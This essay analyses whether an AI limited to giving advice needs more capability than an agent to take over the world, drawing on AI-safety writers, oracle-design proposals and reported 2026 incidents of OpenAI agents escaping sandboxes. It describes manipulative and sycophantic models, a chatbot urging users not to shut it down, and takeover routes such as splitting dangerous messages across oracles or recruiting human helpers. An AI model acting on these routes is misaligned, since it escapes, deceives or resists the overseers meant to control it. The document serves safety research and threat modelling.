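Yudkowsky doubted that fixed procedures could do this, because a program describing a plan's effects has to pick out the ones that matter from an enormous number that don't. If a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everybody's music, a program that doesn't take into account that people value music may leave this out, while one that lists every altered file will give the reader far too much to read. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't work out a route the way he would, yet it shows the route on a map he can follow.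 Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and its predictions were much harder to explain than a route. Karnofsky suspected that the people who worked on it had good ways of examining how it produced them.

Programs can now explain almost anything in fluent prose. Developers built them partly by training for human approval, which is close to the rule that rewards satisfaction, and not by writing a fixed printing procedure. On this point, later developments support Yudkowsky's argument more than Karnofsky's.

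He was much less sure how much safety an adviser would add. He had thought about what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but admitted that he hadn't "made too much progress on saying it precisely". That gain is nearly the same thing as the gap. His examples show that an adviser can do harm without any power to act, but not that it could take over the world at nearly the same level of capability as an agent.

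### Plans that nobody will stop

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* came closer to a direct comparison. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed a superintelligent AI with no objectives except those that users give it. If a user asked this tool to prevent human suffering, it might produce a very long list of plans, many of which work by killing everyone. Few of those plans would look lethal, because each would more likely read as a series of small steps, such as funding one laboratory, emailing one politician and typing a string of commands. Readers would depend on the tool's summary to learn where the steps led.

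The rule for what counts as a good summary therefore has the same function as an agent's goal. Armstrong considered the rule that people in the future must agree the summary was good. A plan to lobotomise everybody, summarised as "cure all humans", could satisfy this rule, because the survivors might agree to anything. People also can't improve the rule by comparing sample summaries of such plans, because they don't know what the plans are. Armstrong thought that training the tool on toy problems and making spot checks would be better than nothing but weak.

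Armstrong did find one difference between a tool and an agent. An agent could start killing people one at a time. A tool would gain nothing by proposing this, because its users would become suspicious after the first death or two and stop. It can succeed only with plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong took this as bad news, since it means that the designers are in effect asking for plans that seduce people. But it also means that an adviser needs extra capability that an agent may not, because it has to find a plan that is acceptable to everyone who carries out a step.

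Armstrong concluded that a tool is slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". His assumption of superintelligence largely determines this conclusion, because we can't learn how much more capability an adviser would need than an agent by comparing them at a level far above what either needs. Suppose that an agent needed a capability of 50 on some scale to take over the world and an adviser needed 80. At 200 both would succeed, and restricting the AI to advice would seem pointless, but at 65 only the agent would be dangerous.

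### The search itself

Nick Bostrom's chapter on oracles and tools in *Superintelligence* (2014) emphasizes how an AI searches for an answer more than the answer it reports. In ordinary software, the programmer works out how to solve the problem. With more capable software, the programmer can state what would count as a solution and leave the machine to look for one. Bostrom saw two ways this could go badly. The machine might find something that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, or a sophisticated search might come to include plans for managing itself, such as acquiring more computing power. A system with a strong enough search would then behave much as if it had a goal, even if its designers called it a tool. Bostrom also suggested that giving a superintelligence an openly agent-like structure could make it more predictable and transparent.

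Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thought that people might build an AI that understood the world much better than humans do but was much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He argued that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete for power, while training an AI to prove theorems or answer questions would reward those traits far less. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

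Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, so calling a task "intellectual" gives no protection if a powerful system with unwanted aims produces the output. He also doubted that training could separate the ability to do science from the ability to seek power. A system trained to drive only red cars will have nearly everything it needs to drive a blue one. He thought a system that learned to do science at a superhuman level, by forming hypotheses about the world and planning experiments, would likewise have most of what it needed to plan how to gain power.

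Yudkowsky made some concessions that leave room for a gap. He thought a system that only produced mathematical proofs for another program to check would be a good deal easier to make safe, because it need not model the world and nobody has to be persuaded of anything. When Ngo asked how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions could go before it decided to take over, Yudkowsky said that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein might matter for once. He thought some outputs from an AI at the lower level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about an AI at the higher level. He expected the gap to provide little extra time. He guessed that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AI from AI that destroys the world if somebody gives it more computing power.

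In a conversation recorded in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker named John says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that decides and acts. Anyone who wants a very powerful plan has to specify a search that won't return plans that kill everyone. This applies equally to an oracle that only outputs plans that would work. For example, some of the surest plans for ending cybercrime would involve shutting down most of the world's computers, and an honest program could report one of them.

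But a disastrous plan is a takeover only if it puts the AI in control. Armstrong expected that plans often would, because a superintelligent AI is among the most useful resources its users have. The best plan for almost any purpose might therefore be to turn the AI into an agent, or to keep returning to it for advice. He wrote that the AI may have no preferences even though its plans favour using it in particular ways. Whether those plans would rank first depends on the request and on how well users' other resources can do the work. The argument describes how accidental takeover could happen, but it doesn't show how capable the adviser would have to be.

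### Predictions that make themselves true

An adviser that never proposes a plan can still alter what it describes. Suppose that a town's petrol station has a 30% chance of running dry this week if nobody publishes a forecast. If somebody does, worried drivers fill their tanks early, and the chance becomes

probability = 0.3 + 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 30% raises the probability of a shortage to 45%, which makes the forecast wrong. Correcting it to 45% raises the probability again, to 52.5%. Further corrections converge on 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. This is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces, so a forecaster who has to be accurate must publish it, even though doing so doubles the chance of a shortage.

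A forecaster who is only trying to score well does have a choice. A common scoring rule counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between the outcome and the forecast. Lower scores are better. The self-consistent forecast of 60% has an average score of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the probability of a shortage to 80% and has an average score of 0.20. A system that took its own influence into account would therefore forecast a shortage with 100% certainty, because doing so makes the shortage more likely and easier to predict.

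In other cases, more than one forecast is self-consistent, so the forecaster can choose between them. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, savers rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct once published, so the choice between them largely determines whether the bank survives. Under the same scoring rule as before, the 5% forecast averages 0.0475 and the 99% forecast averages 0.0099. Training a system to minimise this score therefore favours the forecast that makes the bank almost certain to fail, even though the score does not reward bank failure itself.

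Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about an AI designed only to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions, because it could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. Genewein and colleagues add that such a system would have a reason to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

One remedy is to ask for the prediction that would be right if nobody were going to read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe how to train for this with what they call a counterfactual Oracle. On a small random fraction of occasions, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer against the outcome. On all other occasions the Oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anybody reads what it wrote. The reward is thus

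reward = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is a score that is highest on average for an honest estimate, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains why this works by separating the incentive to influence the world from the ability to do so. An ordinary question-answering system has both. The counterfactual Oracle can influence people when they read its answer, but it can gain from an answer only when nobody reads it. In the bank example, it would forecast a 5% chance of failure (assuming savers stay calm when they hear nothing), and the bank would most likely survive.

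Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company due to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from predictions that were kept hidden. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the ones people read, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read the prediction.

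The method has other drawbacks. Someone has to be able to score a hidden answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors will test the treatment even if they never see the answer. The scoring machine must also resist tampering. If an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second Oracle the same question, because the first Oracle would then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a related design that plans for an imaginary world in which people always see a blank screen, and it has the same difficulty with second Oracles.

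A larger limitation is that people often want advice about what to do. A plan can generally be scored only if somebody carries it out, which is hard to arrange if nobody has read it. The counterfactual question therefore suits forecasts of weather, prices and elections much better than strategy.

### Fewer answers, less influence

For questions of strategy, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose limiting what the Oracle can say. They assume, as a worst case, that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape and could do so by sending at least one possible message. People then write a list of permitted answers that contains no such message. A yes or no answer conveys one bit of information, and choosing from a list of N answers conveys log₂ N bits, so the Oracle can do less with a shorter list.

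Ten yes/no answers carry 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 combinations. A committee could read all of them in advance and decide what it would do in each case. A page of English has about 3,000 letters and, on a common estimate of roughly one bit per letter, carries about 3,000 bits, enough to pick out one of about 10⁹⁰³ possible pages. Nobody could check all of those pages beforehand, and an adviser that knew its reader well could search among them for the most persuasive one.

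Short answers can still be useful as advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine an Oracle that picks the most promising research project from a list. People fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The design works worst for questions where naming an answer makes it likely to come true, such as which share price will rise most next week.

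Short messages can also add up to a long one. Suppose the longest message people trust is 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't check the first half before they receive the second, the two Oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. A single Oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could do the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that people settle each reward before asking the next question, and that the Oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer.

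The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how much depends on it. An officer who asks whether a radar warning is real needs only one bit, and a wrong answer could start a war. Limiting the bits restricts how far the adviser can steer events toward its own plan, but the people who ask the questions decide how much depends on the answers. An adviser that can only choose from a short list of harmless answers may be unable to take over at any level of capability. The argument for a small gap is strongest at the other extreme, for advisers such as ordinary chatbots, which write pages of text to millions of people and adjust each page to what the reader has just said.

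### Flattery

Chatbots also provide some evidence that training on human approval can produce answers chosen for their effect on the reader. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chat assistants and found that all of them tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. An assistant would praise an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and might abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. Human feedback partly explains this, because raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

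In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of its release, after users complained that it praised nearly everything they said. The company thought a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed by weakening other rewards that had limited flattery.

In both cases developers had selected models partly for how people reacted to their answers. That doesn't show that the models chose their words by predicting those reactions. A network could learn a simple habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking, without planning to please them. Its advice would then be biased, but the system need not be goal-directed in the sense this report uses.

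Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found something closer to selection for effects. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards the rest. The models' answers therefore did depend on how each user was likely to respond. But the users were simulated, and the models were trained to get a good rating at the end of a conversation, which is very far from lasting control over humanity. The experiments support Yudkowsky's warning about rewarding satisfaction, but they don't show whether the same training would produce an adviser that steers people over months towards a goal of its own.

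### Answers that the evidence fixes

A thermometer that shows 39°C may lead a parent to call a doctor, but it would show the same temperature if the parent were going to ignore it. An adviser whose answers depend only on evidence, as Bengio's group intends for its Predictor, would resemble the thermometer.

People may rely on such an adviser for everything, and its answers may change history, but nobody and nothing has chosen those answers to bring about a particular future. This makes the objection that text is a kind of action much weaker. An agent's actions are dangerous because it selects them for their results and changes them when somebody interferes.

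The reply covers the bank example only when people ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast, because otherwise the evidence permits two answers. The reply also applies partly to plans. One reader, arguing against Armstrong, made Karnofsky's point that a tool only reports which plans score highest. The evidence determines that ranking once the user has supplied a measure of success. Such a tool could still give a terrible plan to somebody who asked for the wrong thing. But if that person read the plan and refused, the tool would not respond with a more persuasive version.

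## The view that the gap does not last: tools are turned into agents

Some writers accept that an AI that only gives advice would need much more capability than an agent to take over the world, but think this hardly matters because people will soon give it the power to act. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents are worth more to their users than tools and also become more intelligent. Developers who stayed with tools would therefore fall behind on both counts.

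### Why agents are worth more

Gwern's economic argument is that people who ask for advice usually want the result it would help them get. Somebody who asks Google Maps for a route wants to reach the destination. Similarly, an investor wants a profit, and even an excellent tip is of little use if the share will be cheap for only a few microseconds. Only a program that buys the share itself can act in time.

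People also slow a process down. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which an AI works for nine and a person spends one checking the result. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes and the whole job takes about 65. The job is then roughly nine times as fast as before, and no improvement in the AI can make it more than ten times as fast while the check remains. In general, if people's steps take a share h of the original time, speeding up the AI's steps can never make the process more than 1/h times as fast. Dropping the check would cut the job from 65 minutes to five. As the AI gets faster, the check takes up a larger share of the total time, so dropping it speeds up the job by a larger factor.

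A person in the loop can also make results worse. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and the human picked among them, which still helped a great deal. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square. By the time Gwern wrote, the humans mostly prepared openings.

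This weakens the argument that people can inspect advice before they follow it. Someone who introduces more errors than they correct is unlikely to notice a harmful plan, and people who rely on advice for years lose the skill to judge it. Gwern gives the example of drivers who follow GPS directions.

Chess and share trading suit Gwern's argument unusually well, because results arrive quickly and a mistake loses only a game or some money. A hospital might reasonably accept slower advice to avoid errors. He allows that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could delay or even stop the adoption of agents in places. He still expects the pressure towards agents to continue, and thinks buyers will choose them unless they are considerably worse than tools.

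### Why agents might also be more intelligent

The claim about intelligence is less obvious. Gwern starts from the point that the gap can't be negative, because an agent has every option a tool has. The agent can therefore always match the tool, and it can do better wherever actions help. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Gwern acknowledges that the argument leaves open whether the agent is more intelligent, since it might get better results simply because it has more options.

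His main evidence is that a system can learn faster if it chooses what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 strengths of a disinfectant and wants the weakest one that works. It knows that the strongest works, and that any strength above a working one also works. If it must fix its list of tests in advance, it has to test the other 1,023 strengths to be sure of finding the answer. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining strengths each time and finish after ten tests. Real problems are seldom this simple, but Gwern cites adaptive experiments that improve on naive designs by 50% or more.

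He finds similar choices at every level of a neural network's work. While it answers a question, a network can choose which parts of the input to focus on most and how long to compute. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from. A program can also choose the design of another network, and a system with access to the world can run experiments or consult outside databases.

Most of these choices require no power over the outside world. A network that spends longer on a hard question is still an adviser if it only prints an answer. Running experiments and using outside resources do require such power, but people could run the experiments that an adviser recommends, as Karnofsky proposed. The main drawback would be delay, so much of the argument about intelligence reduces to the argument about speed.

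Gwern expects systems to learn many of their internal choices by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. Such training could also produce a system that selects its answers for their effects on people. Developers trying to build a more intelligent adviser might therefore give it goals without giving it tools. It would then have a takeover threshold even if everyone used it only for advice.

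### When the best plan is to let the AI act

Gwern's argument is about what people want from AI, but a tool's own recommendations could also lead people to turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong suggests that doing so might be the best plan for almost any goal, and adds that the smarter the AI, the greater this plan's advantage. People reading the plan might not recognise that it creates an agent, because it could involve copying the tool's software into another program, or the change could be a side effect of something complicated.

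One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that an order to suggest a plan and stop limits how long the tool runs, but not what the plan contains. A user could ask for a plan that leaves no AI running afterwards, but this would help only if the tool interpreted the restriction as the user meant it, and Armstrong thought specifying a small impact was an unsolved problem. He called his case a toy example and said the real question was how far it generalised.

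Another reader suggested that people might make a tool more of an agent through a series of small changes, each of which seemed like a good idea at the time. This requires no superintelligence or hidden plan, and it is closer to what developers have done since.

### Why the agent's threshold would then matter most

Suppose, as before, that an agent needs a capability of 50 to take over the world and an adviser needs 80. If the best systems improve by ten points a year, restricting all of them to advice delays the point at which they could take over by three years, provided the restriction holds throughout. If somebody gives the best adviser tools when it has reached 65, it becomes an agent 15 points above the threshold. People would have had no chance to learn from weaker agents whose attempts were easier to stop.

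A large gap therefore makes conversion more dangerous. Developers can keep improving advisers long after the same models would be dangerous as agents, and a single decision to turn an adviser into an agent can then remove the protection. Anyone who expects that decision should plan around the agent's threshold, T(agent, p). The adviser's threshold is the capability level up to which the restriction to advising can be relied on while it lasts.

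But a three-year delay could be valuable. People might use it to study the models, improve their defences or agree on rules for agents. Its value depends on whether they can prevent anyone from turning an adviser into an agent early, and critics of Gwern's argument disagree with him about that.

### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Gwern with five reasons in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He published them with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note saying that the post was old, had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Byrnes assumed that researchers can already build an oracle that answers honestly and doesn't manipulate people, and asked whether society could then refrain from building general-purpose agents.

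His first reason is that if an oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better one, make the changes themselves and repeat the process. They can also ask it how to design a safe agent. This answers Gwern's claim that tools will be less intelligent, at least if people have time to work this way. A competitor who lets an agent make the changes might be faster.

Byrnes then argued that no safe design avoids the problem of competition. An agent that limits its impact will achieve less than one that doesn't, so somebody will always have an incentive to try a more powerful and less safe alternative. At some point, he argued, people will have to agree to stop, and they might as well stop at oracles, which could already help them develop technology and think more clearly about their decisions. The argument is persuasive if agreement is possible at all, but it doesn't show that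 agreement would be easiest at oracles, where people would give up the most by not taking the next step.

Byrnes offered two further reasons for that. One is that an oracle would be technically harder to misuse. A rogue employee could remove the permission step from an agent that asks before acting, whereas turning an oracle into an agent would take more work. He was unsure how much more, and said the barrier was probably not very high. This reason is weaker now, because a language model can already write commands as text, and a fairly simple scaffold can carry them out.

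The other is that people could state and check the rule. Byrnes proposed that general AI systems should do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen", and he thought outside auditors might be able to verify this. They would find it much harder to decide whether an agent's impact was low enough. When a reader asked about a voice assistant that could call an ambulance on request, Byrnes said it would count as an agent. His rule is therefore clear, but it would forbid many products that people find useful.

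Byrnes's last reason, which he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was that oracles may only need to last until better AI has made all present thinking about AI obsolete, so nobody has to plan much further ahead. He called this a cop-out, though he thought it contained some truth.

In the comments, Sotala questioned whether the rule could hold. He argued that a government or company that has gained from each upgrade to its AI will insist that the next one still leaves it with a narrow system, especially if a competitor is about to make the same change. He added that removing the human is sometimes an advantage in itself because the system can react faster. Byrnes replied that he had been arguing that one of two coordination problems was easier than the other, and conceded that the comparison would be moot if both were impossible.

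Karnofsky had also considered competition in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, where he discussed programmers who might release an agent to gain power before their rivals. He doubted that people in such a hurry would use a theory of how to make AI friendly, since applying it would slow them down. He thought the better response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

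That is a sensible answer to a reckless programmer, but the leading developers went on to build agents and sell them openly. Measures against a rogue project would not have stopped them. A general rule would also have had to bind these companies and the customers who wanted agents.

### From chatbots to agents

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben West (2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* which side had been right. One commenter replied that both were "fairly wrong", because a single model could do far more kinds of work than Karnofsky's side had expected, but models were also "extremely non-agentic". The commenter had expected a system to need agency to become so general, and noted that testers had to coax GPT-4 into behaviour that required only a little agency.

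Others disagreed. One pointed to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. Another thought development was clearly heading towards agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. This writer promised to admit being very wrong if, after five more years without such coordination, the best systems were still "basically autocomplete" and couldn't take long series of actions on their own.

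It took much less than five years. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, models it had trained to decide when and how to use tools, including web search and a programming language. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) described them as a step towards "a more agentic ChatGPT" that could carry out tasks for its users. The tools served both of Gwern's purposes, helping the models find better answers and allowing them to do more.

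OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

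These are only stated preferences, and losing coding agents altogether is worse than replacing them with advisers. But a team that would give up two-fifths of its people to keep its agents is unlikely to accept an advice-only rule unless somebody imposes it. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that 101 people answered the survey and that staff still credited humans with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. People at OpenAI seem to have handed over carrying out research sooner than choosing what to research.

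### OpenAI's pause on tool use

The clearest retreat from agents so far began after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way to execute code and assessed other work case by case. Expanded monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by an estimated 20%. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

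On 20 September, a model in a supposedly offline training exercise reached an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the improvements OpenAI had made to its precautions after July were insufficient. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet*. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that it had closed the gap in its controls and had made further attempts to break them.

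So a leading developer, OpenAI, briefly applied something like Byrnes's rule to its best models. This shows that a company can define tool use broadly enough to restrict it and can act within days. But OpenAI always meant the measure to be temporary, and it did not bind any other company.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models kept their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments. OpenAI cut off only the live internet, and gave the models a stored copy of web pages to practise on. Models can "still learn to browse, search, and use applications" there, according to an OpenAI statement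 quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

OpenAI had therefore resumed training agents in a more isolated environment, which was hard to build. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that agents it assigned to test its defences found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws before training resumed. Developers who restricted a model to giving advice would face the same difficulty if the model could attack computers, because they would have to stop it from gaining the power to act as well as withhold that power themselves.

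Full physical separation would be safer but expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said it would require research teams to work at data centres around the world and questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost.

Use of agents inside OpenAI grew after the pause. At the company's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62% from September. Some of this increase may be recovery, since the pause covered the last third of September, and a switch to more expensive models would also raise the figure. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that in December the company reached an agreement with SpaceX that would bring its Astra models to more developers and businesses through the coding tool Grok Build, with stronger protections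 on how customers use them.

OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training has been easier to keep than its pause on tools because, the company says, neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet. It plans to keep the ban until better safeguards justify wider access. But a model that has learned to use stored copies of websites can use real ones as soon as a customer connects it to the internet.

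## The view that there is no single threshold

The example in which an agent needs a capability of 50 to take over the world and an adviser needs 80 assumes that one scale can rank every AI, and that each kind of AI has a single threshold on it. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* treats the danger as a set of alternative scenarios. In the familiar one, an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its developers and then takes over. Every step has to happen, so critics can fairly say that each added detail makes the story less likely. But if several scenarios could each end in disaster, showing that one is far-fetched does not rule out the others.

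In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) had already listed four routes to a decisive strategic advantage and pointed out that an AI could follow more than one. For example, it might gain power gradually as companies handed it more of the economy, and then find a way to make itself far more powerful.

Sotala's later work also considers AI systems that are good at only a few dangerous things. He calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and gives biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as examples. People worry about superintelligence because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities could be just as dangerous, and might be unimpressive at everything else. This is a reply to critics who say that intelligence has too many dimensions for superintelligence to be a concern, since an AI would need to excel only on the dimensions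 a takeover requires. But it also makes a single threshold harder to find, because different combinations of abilities might be enough.

### Catastrophe without control

The abilities an AI would need also depend on how bad an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe. Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as the power to cause ten million deaths. Advisers and agents could be nearly equal in that power even if they differ greatly in their ability to take over the world.

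In his example, one person has authority over a nuclear arsenal. An AI that aimed to start a world war would have to get that person to act, perhaps with a false warning. If the launch and warning systems are not connected to the internet, an agent has to rely on persuasion just as an adviser does, so the gap for this route is about zero. How capable the AI must be depends mostly on that person and on the procedures for checking a warning.

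A nuclear war would not be a takeover, because it would leave nobody in control and might well destroy the power stations and data centres that the AI runs on. To gain lasting control, an AI would need a long series of further successes while people tried to work out what was happening and stop it. An adviser would need people's help throughout, so the gap between the capability thresholds for advisers and agents could be small for catastrophe and large for takeover. But a catastrophe could lower the takeover threshold for both by weakening the institutions that would have contained the next dangerous AI.

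Sotala also discusses the capability at which an AI would first turn against people, which he puts at anywhere from "very low to very high". This range is not an estimate of the capability needed for a takeover. Weak systems that attack early because they fear a rival have little chance of winning, though in one of his scenarios some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Restricting such systems to advice would not necessarily delay their first attempts, since an adviser of any ability can try giving harmful advice and pass it off as an honest mistake.

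### Abilities that rise separately

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had a similar difficulty deciding which AI systems were capable enough to worry about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he settled on systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. In a footnote, he wrote that he had yet to hear a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, meaning that no AI below it could disempower humanity and every AI above it could, and that he was sceptical that one exists. He leaned towards a necessary threshold, and warned that his condition includes some systems that might not be very threatening.

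The footnote is about a general threshold for all AI systems, and Carlsmith was not comparing advisers with agents. He counts a system that can only answer questions as an agent if it plans its answers to further an objective. His doubt is a reason not to quote one figure for every situation, especially as he adds that the power a skill brings can change dramatically with society and technology. But it doesn't show that an adviser in a particular situation has no threshold.

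Suppose that capability consists of several abilities, each scored separately, and that every takeover requires a technology score of at least 60 because the AI has to design some weapon or machine. Somebody must then carry out the plan. An agent can do this itself if its score for execution, meaning skill at long practical jobs, is at least 50, or it can get people to do it if its persuasion score is at least 80. An adviser has only the second option.

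| | Technology | Execution | Persuasion | Average | Shortfall as an agent | Shortfall as an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical system | 60 | 55 | 20 | 45 | None | 60 points of persuasion |
| Persuasive system | 40 | 10 | 85 | 45 | 20 points of technology | 20 points of technology |

An index that averaged the three scores would rate both systems at 45. Yet the restriction to advice is all that stops the practical system from taking over, while it makes no difference to the persuasive one. On this view, the threshold is a boundary between combinations of scores that are enough for a takeover and combinations that aren't. The distance between the agent's boundary and the adviser's depends on which abilities a system already has and which improve.

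A system can also be strong in technology and weak in execution. It might design a dangerous virus but lose track of what it had ordered and from whom. Confining it to advice would remove little of its ability, and a competent laboratory that followed its instructions would supply the missing skill. As models get better at long practical jobs, the same restriction removes more of their ability. The gap between advisers and agents could therefore grow over the years even if nobody changed the rules for advisers.

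Carlsmith considers whether developers could reduce the danger by keeping each AI's abilities narrow. A system that is good at one kind of science but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy seems to him much less dangerous, and it might be about as useful for curing cancer. He also lists narrow systems that could still do great harm. Restricting these systems to giving advice would affect them differently. A system skilled at copying itself onto other computers could no longer do so, though it could explain the method to somebody. A system that controlled automated weapons would lose control of them. A system that designed viruses would need a laboratory's help whether it gave advice or acted as an agent, unless the agent could run the laboratory's machines. A system that could turn an election through social manipulation would keep its main means of influence as long as voters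 kept talking to it.

### Many copies that can only talk

An AI no more capable than a skilled office worker might be dangerous if there were enough copies of it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) estimate how many copies one company could run. They expect the largest AI company in 2030 to have computers that perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI system got as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Each would work around the clock, almost five times the hours of an average American worker. By comparison, the world has about 20 million full-time researchers.

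If these copies were agents with a common aim, they could earn money, rent more servers and develop weapons. They could also recruit people to buy property for them, which would make them harder to shut down. Carlsmith cautions that outperforming the best individual people doesn't mean outperforming the best organisations with the best technology. But millions of copies working well together are an organisation, so each copy might need to be about as capable as a skilled person.

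The argument changes if every copy can only advise. If developers let the copies exchange messages, they could still pool their thinking, which should improve their answers. But they would need people to rent servers or run experiments for them, and people read slowly. Davidson and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o could write 117 tokens a second in January 2025, which is nearly 90 words, while fast readers manage fewer than ten words a second. At those rates, one copy running all day would write about 7.6 million words, while a person reading ten words a second for eight hours would read 288,000. Keeping up with a million copies would take about 26 million full-time readers.

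People wouldn't need to read most of the text, because the copies could discard their drafts and pass on only the best answer. Adding copies would then mainly improve the advice. The number of people willing to act on it, and the hours they had, would still limit how much of a plan they could carry out.

Having many copies also gives an adviser many chances to find a willing helper, but each time it approaches a stranger it risks being reported. Suppose one person in a million would help with an openly suspicious request and one in a thousand would report it. An AI that approached people at random could expect about 1,000 reports for every helper. To avoid this, it would have to recognise the helper beforehand or disguise the request, and both depend on the skill of each copy. The argument from numbers is therefore a good reason to think the agent's threshold is low, but a much weaker reason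 to think the adviser's is. If takeover by numbers is the easiest route for agents, the gap between the two thresholds is probably large.

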